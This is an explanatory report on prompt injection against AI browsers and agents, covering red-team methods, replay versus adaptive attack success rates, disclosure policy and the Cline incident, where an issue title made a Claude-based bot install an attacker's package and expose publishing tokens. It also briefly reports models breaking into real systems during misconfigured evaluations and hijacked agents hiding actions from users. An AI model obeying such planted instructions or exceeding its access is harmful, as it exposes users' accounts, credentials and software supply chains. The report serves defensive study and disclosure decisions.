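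The test conditions can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that the older Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 57.1 per cent of cases, even with safeguards. A buyer who saw only the coding result would not have known about this weakness.

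Google also attacks its own agent automatically. Parker's account of Chrome's defences describes a system that generates malicious sites in a sandbox. The system starts from attacks that security researchers wrote and uses language models to produce more. It prioritises text that could reach many people, such as social media posts and adverts, and attacks that could cause lasting harm, such as by making payments or stealing passwords. Parker gives no success rates.

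Outsiders can't repeat any of these companies' internal tests, because the attack texts, the simulators and the scoring are private. Evtimov and colleagues made the same complaint in 2025 about the benchmarks in vendors' system cards. Secrecy stops thieves from getting working attacks, but when a reported attack success rate falls, readers have to trust that the attacks did not become weaker.

Some promised safeguards are easier to check than others. When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, described a Watch Mode that would pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked away. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, tested this newly announced safeguard on GitHub and on a bank's site, and the agent kept working while he was using another application. His test was informal and may have missed some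 condition that triggers the mode, but one person could run it without any injection text.

### Where containment fails

Testing an agent in a virtual machine doesn't protect the live websites it can reach. Liao and colleagues built RedTeamCUA on OSWorld, an existing virtual machine for testing agents, whose browser had unrestricted access to live sites. If a hijacked agent deleted files on the machine, the tester could restore them, but restoring the machine would not remove a comment the agent had posted on a real forum. Liao and colleagues therefore added private copies of the websites.

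A test can harm third parties even when the tester's own data is fictional. The attack goals in WASP include sending a phishing message to the author of a post and insulting another user in a comment. These victims don't exist on the copy of Reddit, but if a test succeeded on the live site, the researchers would be sending a scam to a stranger.

The network is another weak point. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. Those were not browser tests, but the same precautions apply to browser testers, who should block every outgoing connection except the ones the test needs and confirm before the first run that the machine can't reach an outside address.

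This precaution is incomplete with a commercial AI browser, because the product has to contact its vendor. The Trail of Bits audit found that Comet's agent sessions ran partly on Perplexity's servers. If a vendor's server can fetch web pages, a firewall on the tester's machine doesn't control which pages the server fetches. The vendor may also receive the injection text during the test. That does little harm if the researcher plans to report the flaw to that vendor anyway, but it is awkward if the same text works on a competitor's browser and the competitor doesn't know yet.

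### What an artificial page misses

The more thoroughly a tester isolates an agent, the less its environment resembles a user's. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* reports that small changes to the interface or context can double an attack's success. Liao and colleagues found that the same attack goals succeeded more often in a chat service than on a forum or in shared files. They suggest that agents trust direct messages more, and that sending someone a file is normal in a chat.

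Wang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the size of the error. They repeated part of their benchmark on saved copies of real pages, using BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 and hand-written texts. Email data leaked to X in 27 per cent of runs on the invented pages and 58 per cent on the saved ones. For airline data, the rate fell from 55 per cent to 40. The saved set contained fewer pages, so the choice of pages may explain some of these differences. Even so, testers can't assume that invented pages overstate or understate the danger.

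Copied sites cause a different problem in tests of fixed boundaries that depend on a site's name. A copy of a bank's site at a private address isn't on Chrome's list of sensitive sites, so the agent may open it without asking, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the boundary had failed. To avoid this, the tester can configure the test machine so that the bank's real address leads to the copy. This works if the browser checks the list on that machine, but it may not work if the vendor's servers take part in the check.

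Red teams sometimes need a few runs on live services to show that an attack found on a copy also works on the real site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner used their own accounts, and the Comet exploits used the real Gmail site. The safest setup, within the vendor's bug bounty rules, is a page that only the tester's agent will visit, an account with no real data in it and a receiving server that the tester controls. A few runs can't give a reliable success rate, but hundreds could change the product. OpenAI says it looks for attacks across its services and feeds the techniques it finds into its own attack-and-training process, so later tests in a long series might face an agent already trained on the earlier attacks.

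## What an attacker gains from a published injection text

An attacker can use an injection text from a research paper in two ways. One is replay, which means planting the text unchanged and hoping that an agent obeys it, and this takes almost no effort. The other is an adapted attack, in which the attacker revises the text each time the target agent ignores it. This requires access to the agent and either patience or a program that does the revising. In recent tests, adapted attacks succeeded far more often than replayed ones, but it is less clear how much of that success depended on having a text to start from.

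### Injections from real websites

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared replay with adaptation, mostly using injections from live websites. Several of these researchers work at Perplexity. They started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept the roughly 603,000 that the agent's injection classifier had flagged, plus up to 3,000 a day that matched one of 25 suspicious text patterns.

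Few of these pages contained an attack. After removing duplicates, the team had three models check each page twice for instructions meant to redirect an agent, and kept only pages with at least four positive votes out of six. About 58,000 pages passed, or 5.3 per cent. Further checks cut the number to 32,187, and adding 6,488 injections from an older benchmark brought the total to 38,675.

To protect privacy, a model rewrote the page around each injection and replaced real names, brands and addresses with invented ones. The team dropped a few injections that contained other people's private information and left the rest exactly as the agent had encountered them. Keeping the original wording makes the test fair, because even a small correction can change the result, as the Comet auditors found when they fixed the spelling in one of their messages. It also leaves tens of thousands of attack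 texts in the benchmark with their original goals. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse these texts, but argue that researchers need real examples to build defences.

### Replay and adaptation in the same sandbox

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested what the texts could do by running 1,024 of the benchmark's tasks in a sandbox with working tools, files, messages and invented private data. A checker judged each run against a goal set beforehand, using the agent's final answer, the changes in the sandbox, or both.

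The program, BrowseSafe-Adapt, made up to 64 attempts on each task, always starting with the original text. After a failed attempt, one model analysed the agent's actions and answer to identify why it failed, and another rewrote the injection. The second model could change the injection's wording, formatting and position on the page, but not the user's request or the rest of the page. The program kept an archive of attempts grouped by strategy, so it could return to a promising approach when the latest one stopped improving.

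The table gives the attack success rates for the seven agents, in per cent. An answer-only goal changes what the agent tells the user, while a state-changing goal requires an action, such as sending a message or altering a file.

| Model running the agent | Original text, one attempt | Adapted, state-changing goals | Adapted, answer-only goals | Adapted, all goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
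| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05 | 7.90 | 40.57 | 30.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 28.52 | 81.43 | 65.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 59.45 | 86.00 | 78.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93 | 83.51 | 96.86 | 92.87 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00 | 82.13 | 98.00 | 93.55 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93 | 90.03 | 96.86 | 95.02 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59 | 91.41 | 97.00 | 95.41 |

Replayed attacks succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 per cent of tasks, and adapted attacks on 30.66 to 95.41 per cent. Most of the tasks had answer-only goals (about 700 of the 1,024, judging from the percentages), so the overall rates mainly show how often an attacker could corrupt an answer. The rates for state-changing goals are a better guide to the risk from a thief who needs the agent to act. On those goals, Sonnet 5 looks much safer than its overall rate suggests, but DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 were only slightly more resistant than on answer-only goals.

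The comparison favours adaptation over replay, because the original text got one attempt and the revised versions got up to 63 more. Repeating the original text might have worked on more tasks, but repetition can't explain the whole gap. If each repeat against Kimi K2 had an independent 0.59 per cent chance of success, at least one of 64 attempts would succeed on about 32 per cent of tasks, compared with 95.41 per cent for the adapted attacks.

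The replay rates also count only completed attack goals, and agents acted on the injected text more often than that. In a separate test, a judge model counted any step towards the injected instruction, even an unfinished one. By this measure, Sonnet 5 followed the original text on at least 19.74 per cent of pages, although it had recognised the injections on those same pages when asked to look for them. The agents were told to finish the job without asking for confirmation, which may have made them more compliant. Even a replayed text that steals nothing can spoil the user's task and show an attacker which approach nearly works.

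A learned defence worked much better against replay than against adaptation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a small detector on other pages from the benchmark and put it in front of the Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agent. It blocked 94.53 per cent of the pages carrying the original texts and cut the success rate of replay by about two-thirds, from 4.00 to 1.37 per cent. But after 64 attempts, adapted attacks still succeeded on 84.18 per cent of tasks, compared with 93.55 per cent without the detector. The detector also flagged 6.93 per cent of clean pages, and the agent completed 91.21 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 97.85 per cent.

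Users would have had trouble noticing many of these attacks. In 182 of the 194 state-changing attacks that succeeded despite the detector, the agent also completed the user's task.

### The earlier warning about fixed attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that a defence can stop every familiar attack and still fail against an attacker who adapts. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some were designed to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences.

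One of the defences, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Ready-made attacks from a public benchmark succeeded in as few as 1 per cent of cases, while an automated search for better wording succeeded in more than 95 per cent. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained by its developers to ignore injections, the success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. Nasr and colleagues explain that developers often build a defence around known attacks, so a good score on similar attacks may show only that the defence is fitted to those examples, which a real attacker doesn't have to use.

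Tests of a defence called MELON give a rare measurement of how much an attacker gains from published details of a defence. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise what it has read, and raises an alarm if the model tries to take the same actions as before. An automated search for attacks beat MELON in 76 per cent of cases without knowing how it worked, and access to the paper and code raised that to 95 per cent.

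Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could fail, so they gave their attackers plenty of computing power and sometimes feedback such as a detector's confidence score. They did not try to measure how much effort an ordinary criminal would need, so their rates don't predict how often ordinary criminals would succeed. The rates do show why a vendor can't conclude that its browser is safe just because last year's published texts no longer work on it.

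### How much the starting text helps

The BrowseSafe++ results do not support the claim that a published text is nearly useless until an attacker revises it, or the claim that revision makes it very dangerous.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues included a text if models judged it to be an injection, whether or not any agent had obeyed it, so many of the collected texts may never have worked. The selection also favoured attacks that are easy to recognise, because a text that escaped both the classifier and the 25 patterns never entered the collection. A security researcher's proof of concept has usually worked at least once against a named product, so the low replay rates may understate what a thief could do with it.

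The high rates for adapted attacks don't measure the value of publication either. Every search began with a collected text. The model that wrote the revisions always had information on how that text had failed, and it sometimes went back to the original instead of its recent drafts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report no condition in which the program started with only the attack goal and wrote the first text itself. The rise from 0.49 to 65.23 per cent against GPT-5.5 shows what persistent revision can achieve, but not how much of that an attacker could have achieved without the collected text.

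A fair test would run the same searches with the same goals, agents and limit of 64 attempts, but without the starting text. If they succeeded about as often and as quickly, publication would have saved the attacker very little work. The number of attempts would probably be more informative than the final success rate, since most searches eventually succeed. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, BrowseSafe-Adapt had succeeded on 78.91 per cent of tasks after eight attempts. An attacker without a starting text might need ten attempts to reach the same rate, or fifty, and these results would support very different policies on publishing.

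### What replay would yield at scale

Even a low success rate could be worthwhile for an attacker on a busy page, because replaying a published text takes little effort. If agents made 100,000 visits to pages carrying texts like those in BrowseSafe++, and the measured rates carried over, replay would produce between 490 and 4,000 hijacks. Applying the detector's results would lower the upper figure to 1,370.

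The rates may not carry over to commercial AI browsers, because the tests used models in a research sandbox and a commercial browser may also have a classifier, a confirmation step or a list of sensitive sites. The published replay rates also don't separate thefts from false answers, so some of the hijacks they count would be false answers. But a thief would presumably choose a text with a record of success rather than pick one at random.

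The estimate is also an average over 1,024 different texts. A single text planted on a popular page could do much better or much worse, because everyone using the same AI browser probably has the same model. The text may fail for nearly all of them, but if the model tends to follow it, the attacker could hijack a large share of those users on the first day.

The rates for adapted attacks don't scale up in the same way. The 95.41 per cent for Kimi K2 means that on almost every task, at least one of up to 64 texts worked once. It is not the chance that the winning text would work again on the next visitor's agent, which might have a different request and different pages open. An attacker would need to rerun that text many times to learn how reliable it was.

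### Texts that have already worked

An injection text that has already worked is more likely to succeed than an untested one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The models ran as agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all the scenarios, hide this from the user. Only 8,648 attempts succeeded.

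The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful texts, unchanged, on all 13 models and two others. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 2.5 per cent, and highest against Qwen3 VL 235B, at 53 per cent. During the contest, 0.5 per cent of attempts against Opus 4.5 had succeeded. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was 8.5 per cent in the contest and 45 per cent in the reruns. For these two models, a proven text was thus about five times as likely to work as a contestant's attempt. That overstates the benefit of using somebody else's text, because the reruns on each model included the attacks that had already succeeded against it.

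How useful a published text is to an attacker also depends on which model it first beat. The 44 rerun attacks that had originally beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded 0 per cent of the time on Opus 4.5 and 1 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues caution that the attacks may have looked more transferable than they were, because contestants could adapt a strategy that had worked on one model for use on others. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* reports the same pattern on copies of popular websites. Attacks that worked on GPT-5, the most resistant of its six models, worked on the others 82.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 per cent for attacks that had worked on DeepSeek-R1. A demonstration against the best-defended AI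 browser may therefore put users of other browsers at more risk than a demonstration against a weak one.

Old injection texts may work less often on newer models. The replayed attacks worked 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the difference arises because the collection included contest attacks made against the older model but none made against the newer one. All these models are now old. The contestants could also see the conversation leading up to the injection, which a stranger planting text on a web page normally can't.

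An attacker may need to change very little to make a text work elsewhere. In the contest, one group of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Those scenarios had different attack goals, which is direct evidence that an attacker can put a new goal into an old template and still succeed. In the TRAP benchmark, adding a reference to the user's task, such as the event whose details the user wanted, raised the success rate by up to nearly six times. An attacker can make either change without a search program or much skill.

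### Copying in a hacking game

These experiments show what a copied text can do, but they did not test whether people would bother to copy it. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied this question using 563,349 attack records from Tensor Trust, an online game about prompt injection. Each player protected a virtual bank account with instructions to a language model, and tried to rob other accounts by sending text that would make their models grant access. A successful attacker took 5 or 10 per cent of the victim's balance. Victims could then read the winning text in full in their attack history, which was meant to help them repair their defences.

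Active players send and receive more attacks than others, so simply comparing players would have been misleading. Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared different texts for the same player at the same moment. They matched each text a player received with up to five others that the player had not used before and did not receive in the next two weeks. Other people had sent these comparison texts in the previous 24 hours to players with similar balances and the same model.

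Players took 10.0 per cent of the texts that had beaten them and used them against somebody else within a week, compared with 0.03 per cent of the matched texts. Of the reuse of winning texts within two weeks, 81 per cent happened on the first day. Players reused only 0.72 per cent of failed texts. They also showed little interest in texts that had almost worked, where the model began by granting access but then added other words, so the attack didn't count.

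Players might have found the texts elsewhere, such as in a chat group they shared with the attacker. Chen, Zheng and Zhu checked this by looking at other texts the same attacker had sent to other people. Players used those no more often than the matched texts, so a general connection with the attacker doesn't seem to explain the copying. But the researchers did not control who received which attack, and an attacker may have shared one particular text outside the game.

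When players copied a text they had received before they first used it, they succeeded 16.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent for texts they were the first to submit. Received texts made up 8.9 per cent of the attacks in this analysis but 23.2 per cent of the successful hijacks. This comes closer than BrowseSafe++ to comparing attackers with and without a starting text, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because the players who copied were mostly those already attacking a lot, and they chose which texts to copy.

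Seeing a working attack didn't turn many defenders into attackers. Players who had attacked nobody in the previous week were only 0.4 percentage points more likely to reuse a text that had beaten them than one that had failed. Among those who had made at least 50 attacks, the difference was 17.4 points. Of the 3,244 players who attacked others, only 6 began with a text they had received. This fits the argument that publication mainly helps people who are already looking for attacks, but the players had joined a game about attacking, so it is weak evidence about the general public.

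### Repair after a successful attack

The attack history also helped defenders. When victims returned to the game within a week of a successful attack, they changed their defence 78 per cent of the time. But they returned within a week after only 27 per cent of successful attacks, so 21 per cent of all successful attacks were followed by a changed defence. After a player changed their defence, the success rate of very similar texts fell by 24.5 percentage points more against that player than against other defenders. This estimate is based on only 203 cases, with a plausible range from about 13 to 36 points.

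Players' repairs were often incomplete. The exact text that had beaten a player succeeded in 86 per cent of further attempts before the player changed the defence and 36 per cent afterwards. One player's repair also didn't protect others, as similar texts succeeded against other defenders about a quarter of the time both before and after the change. Unlike a player, who couldn't repair defences for the whole game, an AI browser vendor can update its product for all its users, but it can't update a competitor's product.

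The speed with which players copied each other's attacks is the most worrying result for anyone publishing a working text before a fix is ready. Still, the game was unusually favourable to copying. It rewarded attacks, victims lost only virtual money, and the targets were 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant and PaLM 2. Players sent their texts directly to the model instead of hiding them on web pages. They also learned about each attack by losing to it, whereas someone reading a research paper has only the researcher's claim that the attack works.

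### Fresh texts and old ones

The 10.0 per cent in Tensor Trust is the share of winning texts that players chose to copy, while the 0.49 to 4.00 per cent in BrowseSafe++ is the share of tasks on which a copied text worked. These results are compatible because it can make sense to copy a fresh, proven text within hours even though most old texts fail against new agents.

Players in Tensor Trust knew that a text had just succeeded, and they could immediately try it on accounts guarded by the same few models. The texts in BrowseSafe++ came with no record of success, and some were a year old when the researchers tried them on agents that the texts' writers may not have had in mind. The contest texts that Dziemian and colleagues reran fall between these two cases, because all of them had worked before but most of the reruns were on a different model. Their success rates ranged from 2.5 to 53 per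 cent.

The comparison doesn't show how quickly a text loses its value, because the studies differ in much more than the age of the texts. BrowseSafe++ could help answer that question because its production injections are all dated. A researcher could replay them against a single agent and see whether the older ones fail more often. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used the dates to show that new combinations of technique, position and goal appeared throughout 2026, but they did not report replay success by date.

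## Whether public exploits have led to real attacks

Security researchers debated whether to publish software exploits long before AI browsers existed, and several studies have since measured what attackers did after publication. Attackers often strike soon after a flaw becomes public, but it is harder to show that publication caused the attacks. There is much less evidence about AI agents. In one well-documented case, the compromise of the coding agent Cline in early 2026, the attacker seems to have copied a researcher's test before the researcher published anything.

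### When publication helps defenders

The security writer Bruce Schneier makes the classic argument for full disclosure, which means publishing the details of a flaw as early as possible, in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). He argues that secrecy works only if attackers can't find flaws themselves and vendors spend money fixing flaws that nobody knows about, and he thinks both assumptions are false. He says a flaw hurts users much more than it hurts the vendor, so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem and fixes it when the publicity gets bad enough. He recalls that vendors ignored private reports, then dismissed announcements without details as "theoretical", and started fixing flaws only when researchers published everything. In his view, warning the vendor first works only because the vendor expects publication to follow.

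OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report, and other AI browser vendors declined coordinated disclosure with Trail of Bits.

Schneier's claim that attackers will find the flaws anyway has weaker support. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* describes research by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart on exploits for flaws that were not yet public. If two groups rarely find the same exploit, others may not find an unpublished one for a long time. But an attacker who wants a working injection text doesn't need to find the same words. Contestants in Dziemian and colleagues' study found thousands of texts that worked, so withholding one would have left many others to find.

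Swire (2004) wrote *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* to explain why programmers said that obscurity gives no security while soldiers said that loose lips sink ships. He asks how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. In the open-source view, it mostly helps defenders, while in the military view it mostly helps attackers. Disclosure can also help both sides, which is a reason to share information only among trusted defenders. It can also help neither, because everyone already knows the information.

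Secrecy helps most against a first attack, and much less when attackers can probe a defence repeatedly with little effort, as they can with a firewall or a mass-market program. Its value depends on how much attackers learn from each attempt, how often they can repeat it, whether they share what they learn, and how well defenders can adjust.

The BrowseSafe-Adapt searches showed that attackers can learn a lot from a failed injection. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack warns that defenders find it hard to estimate how much attackers learn, and that those who guess too low will expect a secret to last for weeks when it won't. Swire agreed in reply that this is often hard to estimate.

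On a security mailing list, the security researcher Dave Aitel objected that attackers can run any program as often as they need to. Swire answered that this isn't always true of software running on someone else's system (quoted in Aitel, 2004, *Re: Security & Obscurity*). Commercial AI browsers fall somewhere between the two positions. The model usually runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor could notice a customer testing hundreds of injections and close the account, but the customer could open another.

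Sharing takes almost no effort, and players of Tensor Trust who copied a text that had beaten them usually did so within a day.

How well defenders can adjust depends on the defence. A vendor can close a hole in a fixed boundary by correcting the code, but retraining a learned defence doesn't guarantee that it will stop the next variant of the attack.

Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them to install a defence. By this reasoning, the case for publishing is weaker for the main AI browsers, since a few companies make them and a researcher can write to each one, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner did. It is stronger for the many organisations that connect a model to an inbox or a bug tracker themselves, because no researcher has a list of them.

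### Flaws that are hard to patch

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against simply adopting the habits of software security. They argue that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Harmful uses of AI often exploit social habits instead. When criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive by phone, they relied on people recognising each other by voice, a habit that software updates can't change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

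Their argument concerns people using AI to cause harm, not flaws in AI products, so it doesn't directly apply to prompt injection. But two of their questions for judging any disclosure are useful here. The first is how easily a fix can reach everyone who needs it. An AI browser's vendor can do this easily by updating the model or classifier centrally, much as a website's owner can change the site. The second is whether a superficial change would remove the weakness or whether it is built into the system. In an AI browser, the model's trouble telling the user's request from the page's text is built in, so a superficial change wouldn't remove it.

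In this respect, prompt injection resembles a flaw in physical locks that a researcher published in 2003. The flaw let someone with an ordinary key to a building work out its master key, and the researcher knew of no simple and completely effective remedy except replacing the master-key system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though he had followed the customs of his own field, computer security.

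Shevlane and Dafoe also point out that a publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use it but not skilled enough to have discovered it. Few people fit this description when a paper reports a difficult scientific result, but many do when it includes a ready-made exploit. An injection text is an extreme example of a ready-made exploit, although reusing one often fails.

### What attackers did after software flaws became public

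*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) describes the study, first presented in 2012, that people most often cite for the danger of disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for malicious files that had exploited a flaw before it became public. They found 18 such flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, which attackers had been exploiting for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the records showed between 183 and 85,000 more malicious files a day for these flaws, an increase of up to five orders of magnitude.

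That is an increase in the number of different files, not the number of victims. Attackers may have repackaged the same exploit many times. Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains the whole increase, and think other criminals were reusing exploits that had already worked. Attackers already had exploits for all 18 flaws, so the study shows how attacks spread once a flaw is known. It doesn't show what would have happened if researchers had published exploits that no criminal had yet written, or if the flaws had stayed secret.

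*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a limited way. After full disclosure, the risk of a first attack was higher, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets. The total volume of attacks was unchanged, but they came earlier. The effect was greater when many flaws were being reported, perhaps because attackers preferred to strike when security staff were busy.

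If AI browsers follow the same pattern, publishing a working attack text before a fix is ready would do most of its damage in the first days. Publishing it after the fix would do less damage, provided the fix also blocks variations of the text.

More recent studies differ widely on how quickly exploit code appears. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) matched 14,933 public proofs of concept to 7,031 software flaws. When a serious flaw had been exploited and had a public proof of concept, the code appeared a median of 12 days after disclosure. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, studied 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and found a median of 610 days. Their sample wasn't limited to serious flaws, and they counted only proofs of concept in their own database, which misses code published earlier elsewhere. Neither figure measures the time from the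 code's publication to the first attack.

Public exploit code can also help defenders. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* presents a method for turning it into rules that search a company's logs for signs of an attack, and evaluates the method on 45 flaws. For 33 of them, a public proof of concept in Python appeared a median of 22 days before the first public detection rule. Defenders could have used the code to write a rule during that time, though attackers could have used it too.

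### Why timing doesn't prove cause

Attackers and security researchers both prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, affect widely used software and give control of the machine. Such flaws tend to attract both public exploits and attacks, even if no attacker reads the public code. Attacks can also come first and prompt a researcher to write the exploit. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a study of 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, of which 97 were zero-days, meaning that attackers were using them before defenders could install a fix. Published code is unlikely to explain how most of those attacks began.

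Poor records can make the link between public exploits and attacks look even stronger when publications are recorded as attacks. Of the 5,620 exploitation dates in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's first measurement, 2,225 were actually the dates when someone published exploit code. A data-collection program had recorded every entry from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploits, as an observed attack. Removing these false attacks cut the number of flaws apparently exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86.

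Even the corrected dates are a poor guide to when attacks began. Of the 3,756 dates left in the final measurement, 2,401 were when a catalogue listed the flaw, sometimes years after the first attack. Only 875 came from first-hand observations, nearly all by honeypots, decoy systems set up to attract attackers.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of disclosure. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws. The number of flaws these firms disclosed more than doubled relative to Chinese technology firms, which were barred from using the model. The number of the US firms' flaws that attackers exploited did not change, though it should have risen if disclosure itself led to many new attacks. The share exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage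 points relative to the Chinese firms, from a starting rate of 1.4 per cent.

This result supports disclosure in general, including announcing flaws that vendors have fixed, but it gives little guidance on whether to publish an injection text that still works. The firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and a public record of a flaw needn't include an exploit. Anthropic also chose which firms got access, and Chinese firms operate under different disclosure rules.

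### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source coding agent, not a browser. The attacker hijacked a separate bot, built on Anthropic's Claude, which Cline's maintainers had added to their project on the code-sharing site GitHub on 21 December 2025. The bot read issues (bug reports and requests) and could run commands on the machine where it worked. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, so the bot, like an AI browser, was open to indirect prompt injection.

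The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger in late December. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains how an attack could work. The attacker opens an issue with a title that looks like an error message and tells the bot to install a package first. Installing the package runs the attacker's script. The bot had no access to Cline's publishing tokens, the credentials for releasing a new version, but the script could tamper with stored files that Cline's nightly release job reused, and that job did have the tokens. The tokens belonged to the nightly test version, but they could also be used to publish the version for ordinary users of Cline, which had recently reached five million installs.

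Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026, through GitHub and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on 8 January, to the chief executive on 18 January and to the company again on 7 February, but the only response was a ticket number. He published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable bot within 30 minutes.

On 17 February, someone used one of Cline's tokens to publish an unauthorised version of its command-line tool on npm, a registry from which developers install software. In Cline's own *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) says the only change was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. The version was available for about eight hours. Likhith (2026), writing for the security firm StepSecurity, says it was downloaded about 4,000 times.

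The harm was therefore small, but Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out that a more ambitious attacker could have sent malicious code to every developer whose Cline extension updated automatically. Snyk has a security partnership with Cline, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

### A proof of concept copied before publication

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that the attack started before Khan's blog post, although the malicious package's appearance eight days after the post could suggest that the post had given the attacker the method. Using an AI investigation tool and an archive of public GitHub activity, he recovered a deleted issue that had an injection in its title from Cline's real repository. An unknown user had opened the issue on 28 January, 12 days before the blog post,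 then closed it about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error".

Khan had tested the attack on a copy of Cline's repository, which kept his experiments away from the real project. But the copy was public, and according to Bargury, anyone could read the injection texts in its test issues from 2 January. Khan confirmed that the copy had been public "until recently".

The report that the attacker copied Khan's test is well supported, but the copying is an inference because no published record shows the attacker opening Khan's repository. The strongest evidence is that the attacker's text named the same helper package as several of Khan's test issues. The example text in Khan's later blog post used a different name. The attacker could have thought of the general method independently, because the security firm Aikido had already publicly described this kind of misconfiguration,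 but they are much less likely to have chosen the same package name by chance.

Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug bounty hunter giving a demonstration, because the package installed only legitimate software and the same account had tested a repository where another company invited such attempts. This is plausible, but nobody has publicly identified the person or proved that whoever opened the issue in January also published the package in February.

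The attacker may also have used Cacheract, a tool Khan had released that automates tampering with stored files. It wasn't specific to Cline, but Khan found what looked like traces of it in failed release jobs between 31 January and 3 February. If the attacker used it, it helped them reach the tokens after the injection text got them into the bot's machine.

### Why the fix didn't stop the attack

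Removing the bot prevented new injections but didn't invalidate tokens that had already been stolen. Cline replaced the tokens for two extension stores. According to Rizwan, Cline's staff also tried to remove the exposed npm token, but they deleted the wrong one and left the exposed one active. When they checked npm's management page, it showed no active tokens because the exposed one didn't appear in that view.

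On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working Cline credentials, and Khan passed the message on to Cline. The next day, Cline told him that it had revoked all the old tokens. It corrected this only after the unauthorised release on 17 February.

It is unlikely that someone learned the method from Khan's blog post and then stole the token. They would have had about half an hour to act before Cline removed the bot, and the nightly release job, which ran at about 2 a.m. UTC, would have had to run after they tampered with its files. The thief almost certainly had the token already. The publicity may have encouraged them to use it, but there is no direct evidence of that.

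The case supports Schneier's view of vendors, because Cline fixed the flaw within 30 minutes of publication, after more than five weeks of private messages had not led to a fix. It also shows the danger of exposing a working attack text before a fix. Anyone who came across the public test repository could see Khan's method, while Cline's users had no warning.

The damage would be even harder to repair after a similar theft from users of an AI browser. In the Comet demonstration, the agent gave the attacker a one-time password. Updating the browser would not have removed the attacker from any account they had already entered, and a browser vendor usually can't revoke access to accounts at another company's mail service or bank.

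### Looking for copied injections on live websites

The BrowseSafe++ collection shows that people plant injections on ordinary websites, but it doesn't show where those people got the idea or how many users they harmed.

To trace an injection to published research, an investigator needs a distinctive detail that appears in both, like the package name in the Cline case, and evidence that the research came first. Researchers could compare the dated BrowseSafe++ injections with published proofs of concept. A close match would be good evidence of copying, but finding no match would prove much less, because an attacker can ask a language model to reword a text while keeping the method.

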